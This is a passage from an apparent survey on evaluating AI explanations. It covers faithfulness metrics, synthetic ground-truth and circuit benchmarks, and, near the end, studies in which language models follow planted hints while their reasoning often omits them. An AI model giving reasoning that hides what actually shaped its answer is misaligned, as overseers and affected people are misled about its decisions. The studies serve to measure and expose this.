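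People can also choose a test according to the question they need answered. An auditor who wants to know whether applicants' postcodes alone could lead to refusals needs a test like sufficiency. An applicant who wants to know whether correcting an error would help needs a test like comprehensiveness, but one that replaces the error with the correct value. Shanklin and colleagues work through such choices for the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

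Their second argument is weaker. Because their formula reproduces each metric's rankings exactly, they infer that the metrics define different quantities rather than measuring one quantity imperfectly. But an exact description of what a broken thermometer measures would not show that it was designed to measure something other than temperature. To tell whether a metric is faulty, we need to know what its designers wanted to measure.

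Some metrics seem to be faulty by that standard. In *DocXEval*, monotonicity gave most explanations a score of 0 and left all or nearly all the methods statistically indistinguishable, so it did little to separate good methods from bad ones under any definition of faithfulness. Deletion and ROAD both test whether removing the top-ranked pixels affects the prediction, and they differ mainly in how they replace those pixels. If the black pixels used in deletion confuse the model, the result is wrong even as a measure of what deletion is supposed to test. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can be part of the definition in some settings and a source of measurement error in others.

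Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), whom they quote, concluded that some faithfulness metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The two views are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If two metrics test different claims, the user has to decide which claim matters. If they test the same claim and still disagree, at least one needs to be fixed or replaced. Researchers can only tell these cases apart if they first state precisely which claim each metric tests, including what they mean by the absence of a feature.

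The large comparisons did not separate the two causes of disagreement. LATEC's metrics differ in the claims they test, the number of pixels they remove and the values they replace them with, so we cannot tell from its results how much each difference contributes.

### Standard metrics, composite scores and thresholds

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) calls for standardised metrics, arguing that regulators will otherwise struggle to check whether AI systems meet legal requirements. Standards would make results easier to compare and make it harder for companies to pick the metric that gives them the best score. But a single standard metric would also determine which claim about an explanation gets tested. If regulators chose comprehensiveness, a lender could score well by naming the short credit history without mentioning the missed payments.

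A standard could instead specify a metric for each purpose, along with the replacement values and the number of features to remove. Companies would then have less freedom to choose, while an auditor and an applicant could still use different tests.

Combining several metrics into one score does not avoid the choice between them. A natural composite is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, where higher is better. In the loan example, both explanations with one feature score −0.3 and both with two features score 0.3, even though one explanation in each pair is better on sufficiency and the other on comprehensiveness.

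Klein and colleagues give other reasons not to average raw scores. Some metrics have no upper limit, some are correlations while others are distances, and a few extreme values can dominate the average. They propose ranking the methods separately on each metric, then reporting the average rank and how much the ranks vary. Under this approach, Expected Gradients was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, although none of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested it.

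Ranks make metrics with different scales comparable, but they lose the size of the scores. The best of 17 methods may still be poor, and its lead over the second may be negligible. In *DocXEval*, many differences in rank were not statistically significant. An average rank also depends on which metrics the researchers include. For example, deletion and pixel flipping are almost the same test, so including both gives that test about twice the weight.

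A bank cannot tell from a ranking whether an explanation is good enough to use. It needs a threshold, and most metrics do not have one. Klein and colleagues say that the raw scores have no inherent meaning. In the loan example, a comprehensiveness threshold of 0.5 would reject every one-feature explanation, because the highest possible score is 0.3. We can find that maximum by trying every option when there are three features, but not when an image has 50,000 pixels.

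The same threshold may not suit different datasets either. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three explanation methods on 32 datasets and concluded that the complexity of the data and the distribution of its features affected explanation quality more than the model's accuracy did. One of their metrics ranges from 0 to the natural logarithm of the number of features, so its maximum is about 1.4 for a dataset with 4 features and 7.5 for one with 1,776. A fixed limit would therefore be far stricter for the second dataset.

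A faithfulness score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a random explanation. Saifullah and colleagues made this comparison for AOPC by subtracting the result of removing features in random order. A score above zero shows that the ranking is better than chance, but someone still has to decide how much better it should be for a particular use.

Thresholds also give developers a reason to optimise the metric itself. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, a framework that combines ten metrics to train an explanation method. This may produce better explanations if the metrics are sound, but the method will also learn their faults. An attribution optimised on the infidelity metric, with features removed one at a time, would give both missed payments a share of zero, even though removing both would lower the applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.3.

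Developers could reserve some metrics for a final check, as they reserve test data when training a model. The reserved metrics would have to remove features differently from the metrics used in training. An explanation method trained to do well on deletion would probably do well on pixel flipping too, even if it had only learned which pixels disrupt the model's predictions when blacked out.

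## Benchmarks with a known correct answer

Faithfulness metrics score explanations without comparing them to a known correct one, so when two metrics disagree, it is often impossible to tell which is wrong. Some researchers therefore build artificial cases where they know the correct explanation in advance. They do this in several ways, each with a weakness.

| How researchers make the answer key | What can go wrong |
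|---|---|
| Generate data by a rule they wrote, and treat the features in the rule as the correct explanation | The trained model may not use the rule |
| Change parts of an artificial input and record how the trained model's output changes | The key answers only the question that those changes test |
| Write a model by hand, or train one to contain a chosen mechanism | The model may be unlike ordinary models |
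| Ask people to mark the important parts of each input | The marks show what people consider relevant, so the benchmark measures plausibility |

Human marks appear mainly in text benchmarks, as Moustafa notes in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (2025). These marks have the same problem as the loan officer's marks described earlier.

### Answers taken from the data

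*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype online platform that scores feature attribution methods on artificial images. Many of the images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. In one task, a classifier must distinguish images with a T shape near the top left from images with an L shape near the bottom right. In another, every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether both were treated the same way. The correct explanation is the pixels that make up the shapes.

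A second dataset uses brain scans of healthy adults. The researchers added three to five artificial lesions to each image. The classifier must decide whether the lesions are round or irregular, so the lesion pixels are the correct explanation.

Anyone with a new explanation method can download the training data and a trained model, then submit code for the platform to run on test images that it keeps private. The platform calculates three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

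- **Precision:** if the shapes cover k pixels, the share of the k top-ranked pixels that lie inside them.
- **Earth mover's distance:** how far the importance in the heatmap would have to move to cover the shapes evenly, rescaled so that 1 means no movement.
- **Importance mass accuracy:** the share of all the importance in the heatmap that falls on the shapes.

Suppose the classifier recognises the T from one of its four blocks. A faithful heatmap would put all the importance on that block and score 1 on importance mass accuracy, but its precision could be as low as 0.25. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem and include importance mass accuracy to deal with it.

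It is harder to score a model that uses something outside the shapes. A suppressor variable has no statistical relation to the outcome but helps a model remove noise from another variable. Suppose a bank's income column includes a one-off bonus that has nothing to do with whether people repay, and a second column records the bonus. A good model could subtract one from the other:

regular income = recorded income − bonus

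The bonus alone does not predict repayment, but changing it changes the applicant's score, so an explanation that left it out would misdescribe the model. Clark and colleagues would consider an explanation wrong if it highlighted the bonus, because they count a feature as important only if it is related to the outcome. They worry that people will misinterpret a highlighted suppressor, for example by concluding that bonuses affect repayment. That concern is reasonable, but it is about how people read explanations, not whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

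Some of the background pixels in these images are suppressors, and Clark and colleagues accept that trained models use them. A low score may therefore mean either that a method is faulty or that it correctly shows that the model uses the background. This makes it hard to interpret their earlier finding that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines and can do worse than an edge detector. The edge detector also has an advantage because the correct answer is usually a shape with an outline.

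Since the answer key comes from the data, a program that searched for tetrominoes and ignored the model could get a perfect score. The platform could detect such a program with the randomisation test described earlier.

Moustafa used the same approach for tabular data. Each dataset has 10,000 rows and 48 features. The rows fall into groups, and each group's labels follow one of 12 rules, such as a threshold on the sum of ten squared features. The dataset records which rule and features produced each label, so every row has its own correct answer. Moustafa generated 4,082 datasets from different combinations of rules, trained a standard model on each, and kept 11, ranging from the one where the model performed best to the one where it performed worst.

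This selection makes the weak point worse. A model that predicts badly has probably not learned the rules, so the answer key is least reliable for the hardest datasets, and the overall fidelity score gives those datasets the most weight.

The score for avoiding irrelevant features is also lenient. It is one minus the false positive rate, which is the share of features outside the rule that the explanation wrongly lists. If a rule uses 2 of the 48 features and an explanation lists those 2 and 8 others, the score is 1 − 8/46 = 0.83, even though only 20% of the listed features are correct. Moustafa used the benchmark to compare anchors with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to many altered copies of one input, but published no figures for either.

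### Answers taken from the model

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* takes its answer key from the trained model. It builds on FunnyBirds, a 2023 collection of computer-drawn birds whose class depends on their combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail. To find how important a part is, the researchers remove it and measure the change in the model's output:

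g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

The training images for FunnyBirds include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not an unfamiliar input. This avoids one of the main problems with removal-based metrics. The researchers adapted the approach to three types of data:

- **Silhouettes.** They turned the birds into black-and-white shapes and dropped 3 of the 50 classes, which had differed from others only in colour.
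- **Time series.** They traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance of each point from the centre. To remove a part, they erased it from the picture and traced the outline again.
- **Tables.** They generated rows with three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether 0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) is greater than 0.6. A feature's importance is the change in the model's output when the feature falls by one step.

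They tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP separately, but did not test all nine on any one type of data. Their main score is the overlap between the method's shares of importance (e) and the correct shares (g):

similarity = Σ min(e, g)

If a method gives three features 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the correct shares are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. A perfect match scores 1.

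| Method | How it works | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how fast the output changes with each feature | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline and the input | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to altered copies of the input | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
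| Kernel SHAP | Estimates SHAP shares from samples | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | Covers random regions and records the output | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (fixed regions) | Calculates SHAP shares for stretches of a time series | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP (sliding window) | Does the same with overlapping stretches | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | Fits a decision tree to cases near the input | – | – | 0.784 |

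No method came close to the correct answer for silhouettes. Scores also varied widely around the averages. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.380 with a standard deviation of 0.430, which is close to the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1, so it must have been nearly right for some birds and almost completely wrong for many others.

A different metric reversed the ranking for silhouettes. LIME had the lowest similarity but scored best (0.93) on how well a heatmap separates important pixels from random ones. Guessing would score 0.5. LIME first divides the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background. This helped it find the bird, but it did not identify the parts the model relied on.

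The near-perfect score for Gradient on tabular data has a simple explanation. The answer key measures what happens when a feature falls by 0.01, and the gradient measures almost the same thing. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline of zero, which is a different question. Take a row with x₁ = 1 and the other two features at 0.5, and apply both approaches to the sum inside the rule:

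| Feature | Contribution compared with zero | Share | Effect of one step down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.500 | 65% | 0.00006 | 1% |
| x₂ | 0.177 | 23% | 0.00280 | 66% |
| x₃ | 0.088 | 12% | 0.00140 | 33% |

The first feature contributes most of the total, but the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so a small decrease in x₁ has almost no effect. A method that correctly reported each feature's contribution relative to zero would have a similarity of only 0.36 to the answer key. The benchmark therefore shows that Gradient is good at measuring the effects of small changes, but not that it is the best method for tabular data in general.

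Deriving the answer key from the model still has a clear advantage over the approach in EXACT. The time series classifier was poor, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.63, so a key based on how the data was generated would have been unreliable for it. The removal test measures what the model actually responded to, including its mistakes. A program that found bird parts without using the model could not determine which ones to rank highest.

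The test removes only one part at a time, so the answer key can give interchangeable parts an importance of zero, as with the two missed payments in the previous section.

### Models with a known circuit

Researchers who look for circuits can build the mechanism themselves. Tracr, published in 2023, converts a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. InterpBench, from Gupta and colleagues (2024), is a set of small transformers that each contain a specified circuit for a simple task. A tester can then check whether a discovery method finds the right connections.

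Even when the circuit is known, the correct answer depends on how the tester represents it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, converted ten InterpBench circuits into lists of connections. One circuit's diagram had 30 connections, but the team needed 587 to reproduce the circuit's behaviour, because keeping only the 30 would have cut off signals that InterpBench's own evaluation keeps. The ten converted circuits gave the same answers as their full models at least 97% of the time, so the specified mechanisms do account for the behaviour.

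The main weakness is that these models are small and perform simple tasks with hand-designed circuits. An explanation method that works on them may not work on a language model that learned its own mechanisms.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses ordinary language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks include two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, and indirect object identification, a widely studied task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

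One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. To test a circuit, the researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with activity from a different prompt, for which another answer would be correct. They then calculate:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

m measures how much more strongly the network predicts the original answer than the other one. N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit left intact, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If m is 3 for N, 2.4 for C and −3 for ∅, then f = 5.4/6 = 0.9.

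A method can usually improve f by including more of the network, so the benchmark tests circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. It combines the results into two scores, where k is the share of connections in the circuit:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit produces the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full network's, so 0 is best. This makes the CMD the better guide to faithfulness. The two scores diverge when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. In the example, a circuit with m = 4.5 would have f = 1.25, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

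Neither score measures whether the circuit matches a known answer. For most of its models, the benchmark is a standardised faithfulness test with fixed tasks and private test data. Mueller and colleagues added one model with a built-in circuit for indirect object identification to check whether methods find the right connections.

### Leading methods and whether their scores transfer

The most successful methods build on edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the importance of every connection at once. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give its formula for a connection from component u to component v:

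score = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

The first part is the difference in u's activity between the two prompts, and the second is how fast the task measure L changes with the input to v. EAP-IG averages this rate over several points between the two prompts, which usually gives a better estimate. In the original comparison by Mueller and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG that interpolates between the inputs did best on average.

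*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Two entries did especially well at finding circuits. One, Hybrid-Ens, averages the scores from three versions of EAP and a method that learns which connections to remove. The other repeatedly resamples the training data, discards connections whose effect changes sign between samples, and then uses an optimisation program to choose the circuit.

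| Method | CMD, names task | CMD, multiple choice | CPR, names task | CPR, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid-Ens | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.19 |
| Resampling and optimisation | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.04 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.73 | – | – |

The names task is indirect object identification on GPT-2, and the multiple-choice results come from Qwen 2.5 with 500 million parameters. All three methods do far better than random circuits, but the differences between them are small, and the private test for multiple choice has only 50 questions. Among the new entries, Hybrid-Ens has results for only three of the eleven combinations of task and model, and the resampling method had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama 3.1, much worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG.

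The original results allow a rough check of whether success on a model with a known circuit predicts success on an ordinary one. Mueller and colleagues tested ten methods on indirect object identification in both the model with the built-in circuit and GPT-2. The Spearman correlation between the methods' rankings on the two models is about 0. Exact patching, which replaces each connection separately and measures the effect, had the best CMD on GPT-2 but ranked the true connections in the built-in circuit worse than random scores did. Without this method, the correlation rises to about 0.35.

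This comparison uses one task and two different measures, and several methods tied on GPT-2. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may have worsened its results. Still, the scores provide little evidence that a method's rank on a model with a known circuit predicts its rank on an ordinary model.

### Looking for a concept inside the model

The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable. For example, people who add 17 and 25 carry a one from the units to the tens. Suppose a model does this too, and a researcher has found the activity that represents the carried one. Replacing that activity with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy described earlier, as a percentage.

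The table shows results for Gemma 2, averaged across layers.

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the answer | A city's continent | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this purpose | 76 | 75 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 33 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 64 | 32 |
| All the activity at that point | 43 | 48 | 29 |

The trained directions come from distributed alignment search, which learns from examples of the variable and directly optimises the benchmark's score, so their lead is not surprising. The comparison between SAE features and neurons, which the researchers selected using the same procedure, is more important. SAE features generally did no better than neurons.

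The results for the carried one are no better than chance. The methods may have failed, or Gemma 2 may add numbers without carrying. The benchmark has no answer key that would show which is true.

One team in the competition improved the results in this track by using non-linear maps from the model's activity to the variable. Arad and colleagues describe the gains as significant. But Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm, so the gains may come from the map rather than from a better account of the model. Private test data makes memorisation less likely but does not rule out this explanation. The team could run the same procedure on networks with random weights and report how much of the gain disappears.

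### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Most circuit benchmarks are based on the assumption that a higher faithfulness score means a better circuit. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. They used four language-model tasks for which earlier researchers had identified a circuit, and the ten InterpBench models.

Each circuit has two scores. The faithfulness score F measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. The behaviour score Q is the percentage of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, except on one task, where Q is instead the percentage of correct answers. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the higher F has the lower Q.

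The team ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method produced. The table shows the results for the four language model tasks with resampling, in which the team replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts.

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
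| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

These errors are frequent but mostly small. The team tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so for a task with one answer per prompt, one point of Q equals only three answers out of 300. If two circuits are equally good, which one has the higher Q depends on chance, and many such pairs will count as misranked.

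Larger errors do occur. The team also compared F with two other faithfulness scores, using three ways of replacing activity. In 144 of 15,948 comparisons (0.9%), all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher, with a loss of at least five points.

The type of replacement matters much more. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping some connections in the published ones for others. With resampling, F misranked about 6% of pairs from the language model tasks, and fewer than 1% were misranked with a loss of at least five points. Setting the activity outside the circuit to zero instead raised these figures to 32% and 21%. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding, cited by Seth and colleagues, that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

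### Why the ranking goes wrong

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion". The test replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the network. For example, one component might multiply its output by a value from outside the circuit that is normally 1. If the tester sets this value to 0, the component outputs 0 and the circuit looks useless. A circuit without this component may then score higher, even if it contains less of what the model normally uses.

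To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the error appeared on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the original signals on a random selection of connections outside both circuits and recalculated F, trying up to 50 selections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

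This shows that the ranking depends on signals from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that the distorted signals caused the original error, because 50 attempts provide many chances to reverse a close ranking. A useful control would run the same search on pairs that F had ranked correctly. If it reversed those just as often, the result would show only that the rankings are easy to reverse.

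Q is also open to question as a standard because, like F, it uses resampling. A circuit gets a higher Q if it better reproduces the model's answers when the rest of the network receives signals from other prompts. If such signals can make F misleading, they can also make Q misleading.

In the comparisons in the table above, F and Q use the same kind of replacement, so a difference in context cannot explain why they disagree. The remaining differences are the prompts and the way each score compares outputs. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49:

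| | Mary | John | Distance from the full model (KL divergence) | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.0008 | No |
| Circuit B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Yes |

Circuit A scores higher on F, and circuit B scores higher on Q. Geng and colleagues would count this as an error in F, but circuit A is much closer to what the model computed. They acknowledge that the two scores can differ in this way, and that matching the model's answers does not prove that a circuit contains the right mechanism.

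Average Q fell from 99% to 48% as the team replaced more of the published circuit for indirect object identification, so Q detects serious damage. It is less reliable for separating two nearly equal circuits, where most of the errors in the discovery experiment occurred. It also works poorly for a task that involves completing Python documentation. The published circuit for that task matched the model on only 34% of prompts, and no discovery method averaged more than 38%.

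With InterpBench, a tester can count how many of the true connections each circuit contains, without replacing any signals. This would be a fairer test of F, although any alternative circuit that works equally well would score lower.

### What counts as the same circuit

Benchmarks also need a rule for comparing circuits. Sheng and Fu used an artificial task in which a model predicts the next step of a logical proof. They knew the rules of the task but not the circuit the model had learned.

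In their comparison of attention heads in two versions of the model, described earlier, the overlap (0 for no shared heads, 1 for identical lists) fell from 0.67 to 0.03 when the researchers broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. The fixed rule selected the heads that came first in the network's numbering, so it tended to select the same ones for both versions.

Comparing groups of connections gave an overlap of 0.16, almost the same as the random baseline of 0.155. High overlap can also be uninformative. Repeated searches in one model produced overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, but random circuits of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77.

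Sheng and Fu got a clearer result by testing a prediction about behaviour. Some proofs require one rule and others combine several. The researchers disabled the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. This test required knowing how the tasks were related, but not the correct circuit.

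They recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they handled ties, which random baseline they used, and whether they compared components or connections. A benchmark could specify all of these choices in advance.

### A practical task and a simple rival

Explanation methods can also be tested without an answer key by checking whether they help with a task that has a measurable result. One such task is steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to alter what it writes. If an SAE feature labelled "weddings" really represents weddings, increasing it should make the model write about them. Another task is detecting whether a concept is present in a text. The results mean little without comparison to a simpler method, such as prompting the model to write about weddings.

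AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark. Mueller and colleagues report that SAEs performed poorly on it compared with simple steering methods, which they see as consistent with their own finding that SAE features were no better than neurons. Later experiments by Korznikov and colleagues also cast doubt on SAEs for concept detection, where an SAE with a random decoder did almost as well as a fully trained one.

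In these tests, the researchers chose the concept in advance. This gave distributed alignment search, which learned from labelled examples, an advantage over SAEs, which learn their features without labels. The comparison with neurons is fairer to SAEs, because the researchers selected the neurons and the SAE features in the same way. An SAE could still be useful for finding a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

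Steering and detection tests also measure how useful a method is, rather than whether its explanation of the model is correct. A prompt can steer a model well without explaining how the model works. A method that steers less well than a prompt is hard to recommend for steering, but it may still describe the model correctly.

### What a shared benchmark suite would need

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems. The existing benchmarks suggest what a better suite would contain.

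A stronger benchmark would keep whole tasks private, not just test examples. The private test for indirect object identification in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses new names and objects, but the task is one of the most studied in the field, and researchers have had years to develop methods that suit it. Good results on a task that a method's designers had never seen would be stronger evidence that the method works.

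The organisers would report every result alongside those of simple baselines and controls. For heatmaps, these include an edge detector and a program that ignores the model. For circuits, they include random circuits of the same size, and for SAEs, ordinary neurons and SAEs with random parts. The organisers would also need enough test examples to tell the leading methods apart, and 50 multiple-choice questions may be too few.

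The suite would pair each answer key with the question it answers. An attribution method designed to measure contributions relative to a baseline should not score lower because the key measures the effects of small changes. The suite could include a key for each question and let developers state in advance which question their method addresses.

Some of the models should resemble those in use. The largest model in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and the models with known circuits are far smaller. As a compromise, the organisers could train a known mechanism into a larger language model that also learns from ordinary text. They would then have to check that the model uses the planted mechanism and has not learned another way to do the same task.

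The largest gap is the lack of evidence that benchmark scores transfer to ordinary models. To test this, researchers could rank methods on models with known answers, then use the same methods to predict what will happen when they change an ordinary model. For example, they could use each method to identify the components that make a lending model respond to postcodes, then disable those components and measure whether the response disappears. If the methods that ranked highest on the benchmark also gave the best predictions, a bank would have a reason to choose its explanation method by benchmark score.

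## Testing the explanations language models give of themselves

A bank that uses a language model to assess applicants can ask the model why it refused someone, and will get a fluent answer. The metrics and benchmarks described so far are of little use for checking that answer. A deletion test, for example, needs a score for every feature, and a paragraph about the applicant's debt doesn't include those scores.

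Reasons that a model gives after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. A chain of thought written before the answer may help produce it, because the model can draw on it. But neither necessarily describes the computation that produced the answer.

To test a model's explanation of itself, researchers change something, run the model again and check whether the explanation fits the result. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is weak evidence for or against an explanation.

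### Adding a cue

In the best-known design, introduced in 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned it. A 2025 study by Anthropic used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

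In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, asking 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong option. Five of the six kinds of hint were text, and these changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

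*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post about research at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that all thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong hints. This contradicts Anthropic's earlier claim, made in its safety reports, that hint-based tests no longer worked for newer models because the models had largely stopped following hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed wrong hints on 24% of eligible questions when the hint was a black square beside an option. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most of the others and rarely disclosed them, although GPT-5 had disclosed them fairly often.

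OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of their models' reasoning, as does Anthropic for its newer models. If one of these models rarely appears to mention the hint, the summary may have left it out.

All thirty models disclosed hints more often when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a model that switches to the right answer may have worked it out without the hint, and so have nothing to disclose. When the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint, the median gap fell to 19 points.

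### What a disclosure rate leaves out

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 loan applications through a model twice, the second time with a hint that a manager expects a refusal. The hint changes 100 decisions, and the model's explanations mention it in 30 of those cases, a disclosure rate of 30%.

This number excludes the 900 decisions that stayed the same, so it does not measure how easily hints sway the model. In Young's data, Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest disclosure rate, while Qwen3.5-27B had a much higher rate of 68.3%. But on the same questions, hints changed 612 of Seed's answers and 1,308 of Qwen's, leaving about 369 undisclosed changes for Seed and 415 for Qwen.

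Some of the 100 decisions might have changed even without the hint, because the model does not always give the same answer. If this is true of 20 of them, and none of those 20 accounts mention the hint, then the accounts mention it for 30 of the 80 decisions that the hint really changed, or 37.5%.

Testers also have to decide what counts as disclosing a hint. A model might mention the hint that a professor favours option B, say that it will check for itself, and then argue for B. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied two classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. One searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining cases to three language models. The other was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer relied on the hint.

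| Hint | Phrases, then three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
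| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The phrase search alone gave 74.4%. The classifier also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, but this does not show that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and the Redwood researchers got a figure close to Anthropic's when they used an older Claude model as the judge.

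A model that always named the hint would have a perfect disclosure rate, so testers need to know how often it names hints that made no difference. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Would this change your answer?* by sampling ten answers to each question with the hint and ten without it, then asking the model why it had given its answer. They also trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the results of thousands of earlier experiments. The table shows how often the models named the hint on multiple-choice questions.

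| Model | Hint changed the answer | Hint made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 70% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 59% | 58% |

The test set contained equal numbers of cases where the hint mattered and cases where it did not. On this set, when the untrained Qwen3.5-397B named the hint, the hint had mattered about 93% of the time (38/41). Training nearly doubled the share of hints that mattered that the model disclosed, but lowered this accuracy to about 71% (70/99). Qwen3-8B disclosed more than half the hints that mattered, but it named the other hints just as often, so its explanations gave almost no information about whether a hint had mattered.

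Planting a hint tests only whether a model discloses that hint. A model could disclose every planted hint and still not mention that an applicant's religion influenced its decision.

### Changing the written reasoning

The next design tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the written steps. On many tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning.

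An unchanged answer can also mean that the model noticed the mistake and corrected it. On ordinary tasks these are hard to tell apart, because nobody knows what the intermediate steps should have been. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoids this with an artificial task. Four letters sit in four numbered boxes, and the model has to track a series of swaps, writing down all the positions after each one. Xin replaces one written step with a wrong arrangement and lets the model continue:

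| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | B | A | C | D |
| Altered step | C | A | B | D |
| After swapping 3 and 4, if the model ignores the alteration | B | A | D | C |
| After swapping 3 and 4, if the model follows it | C | A | D | B |

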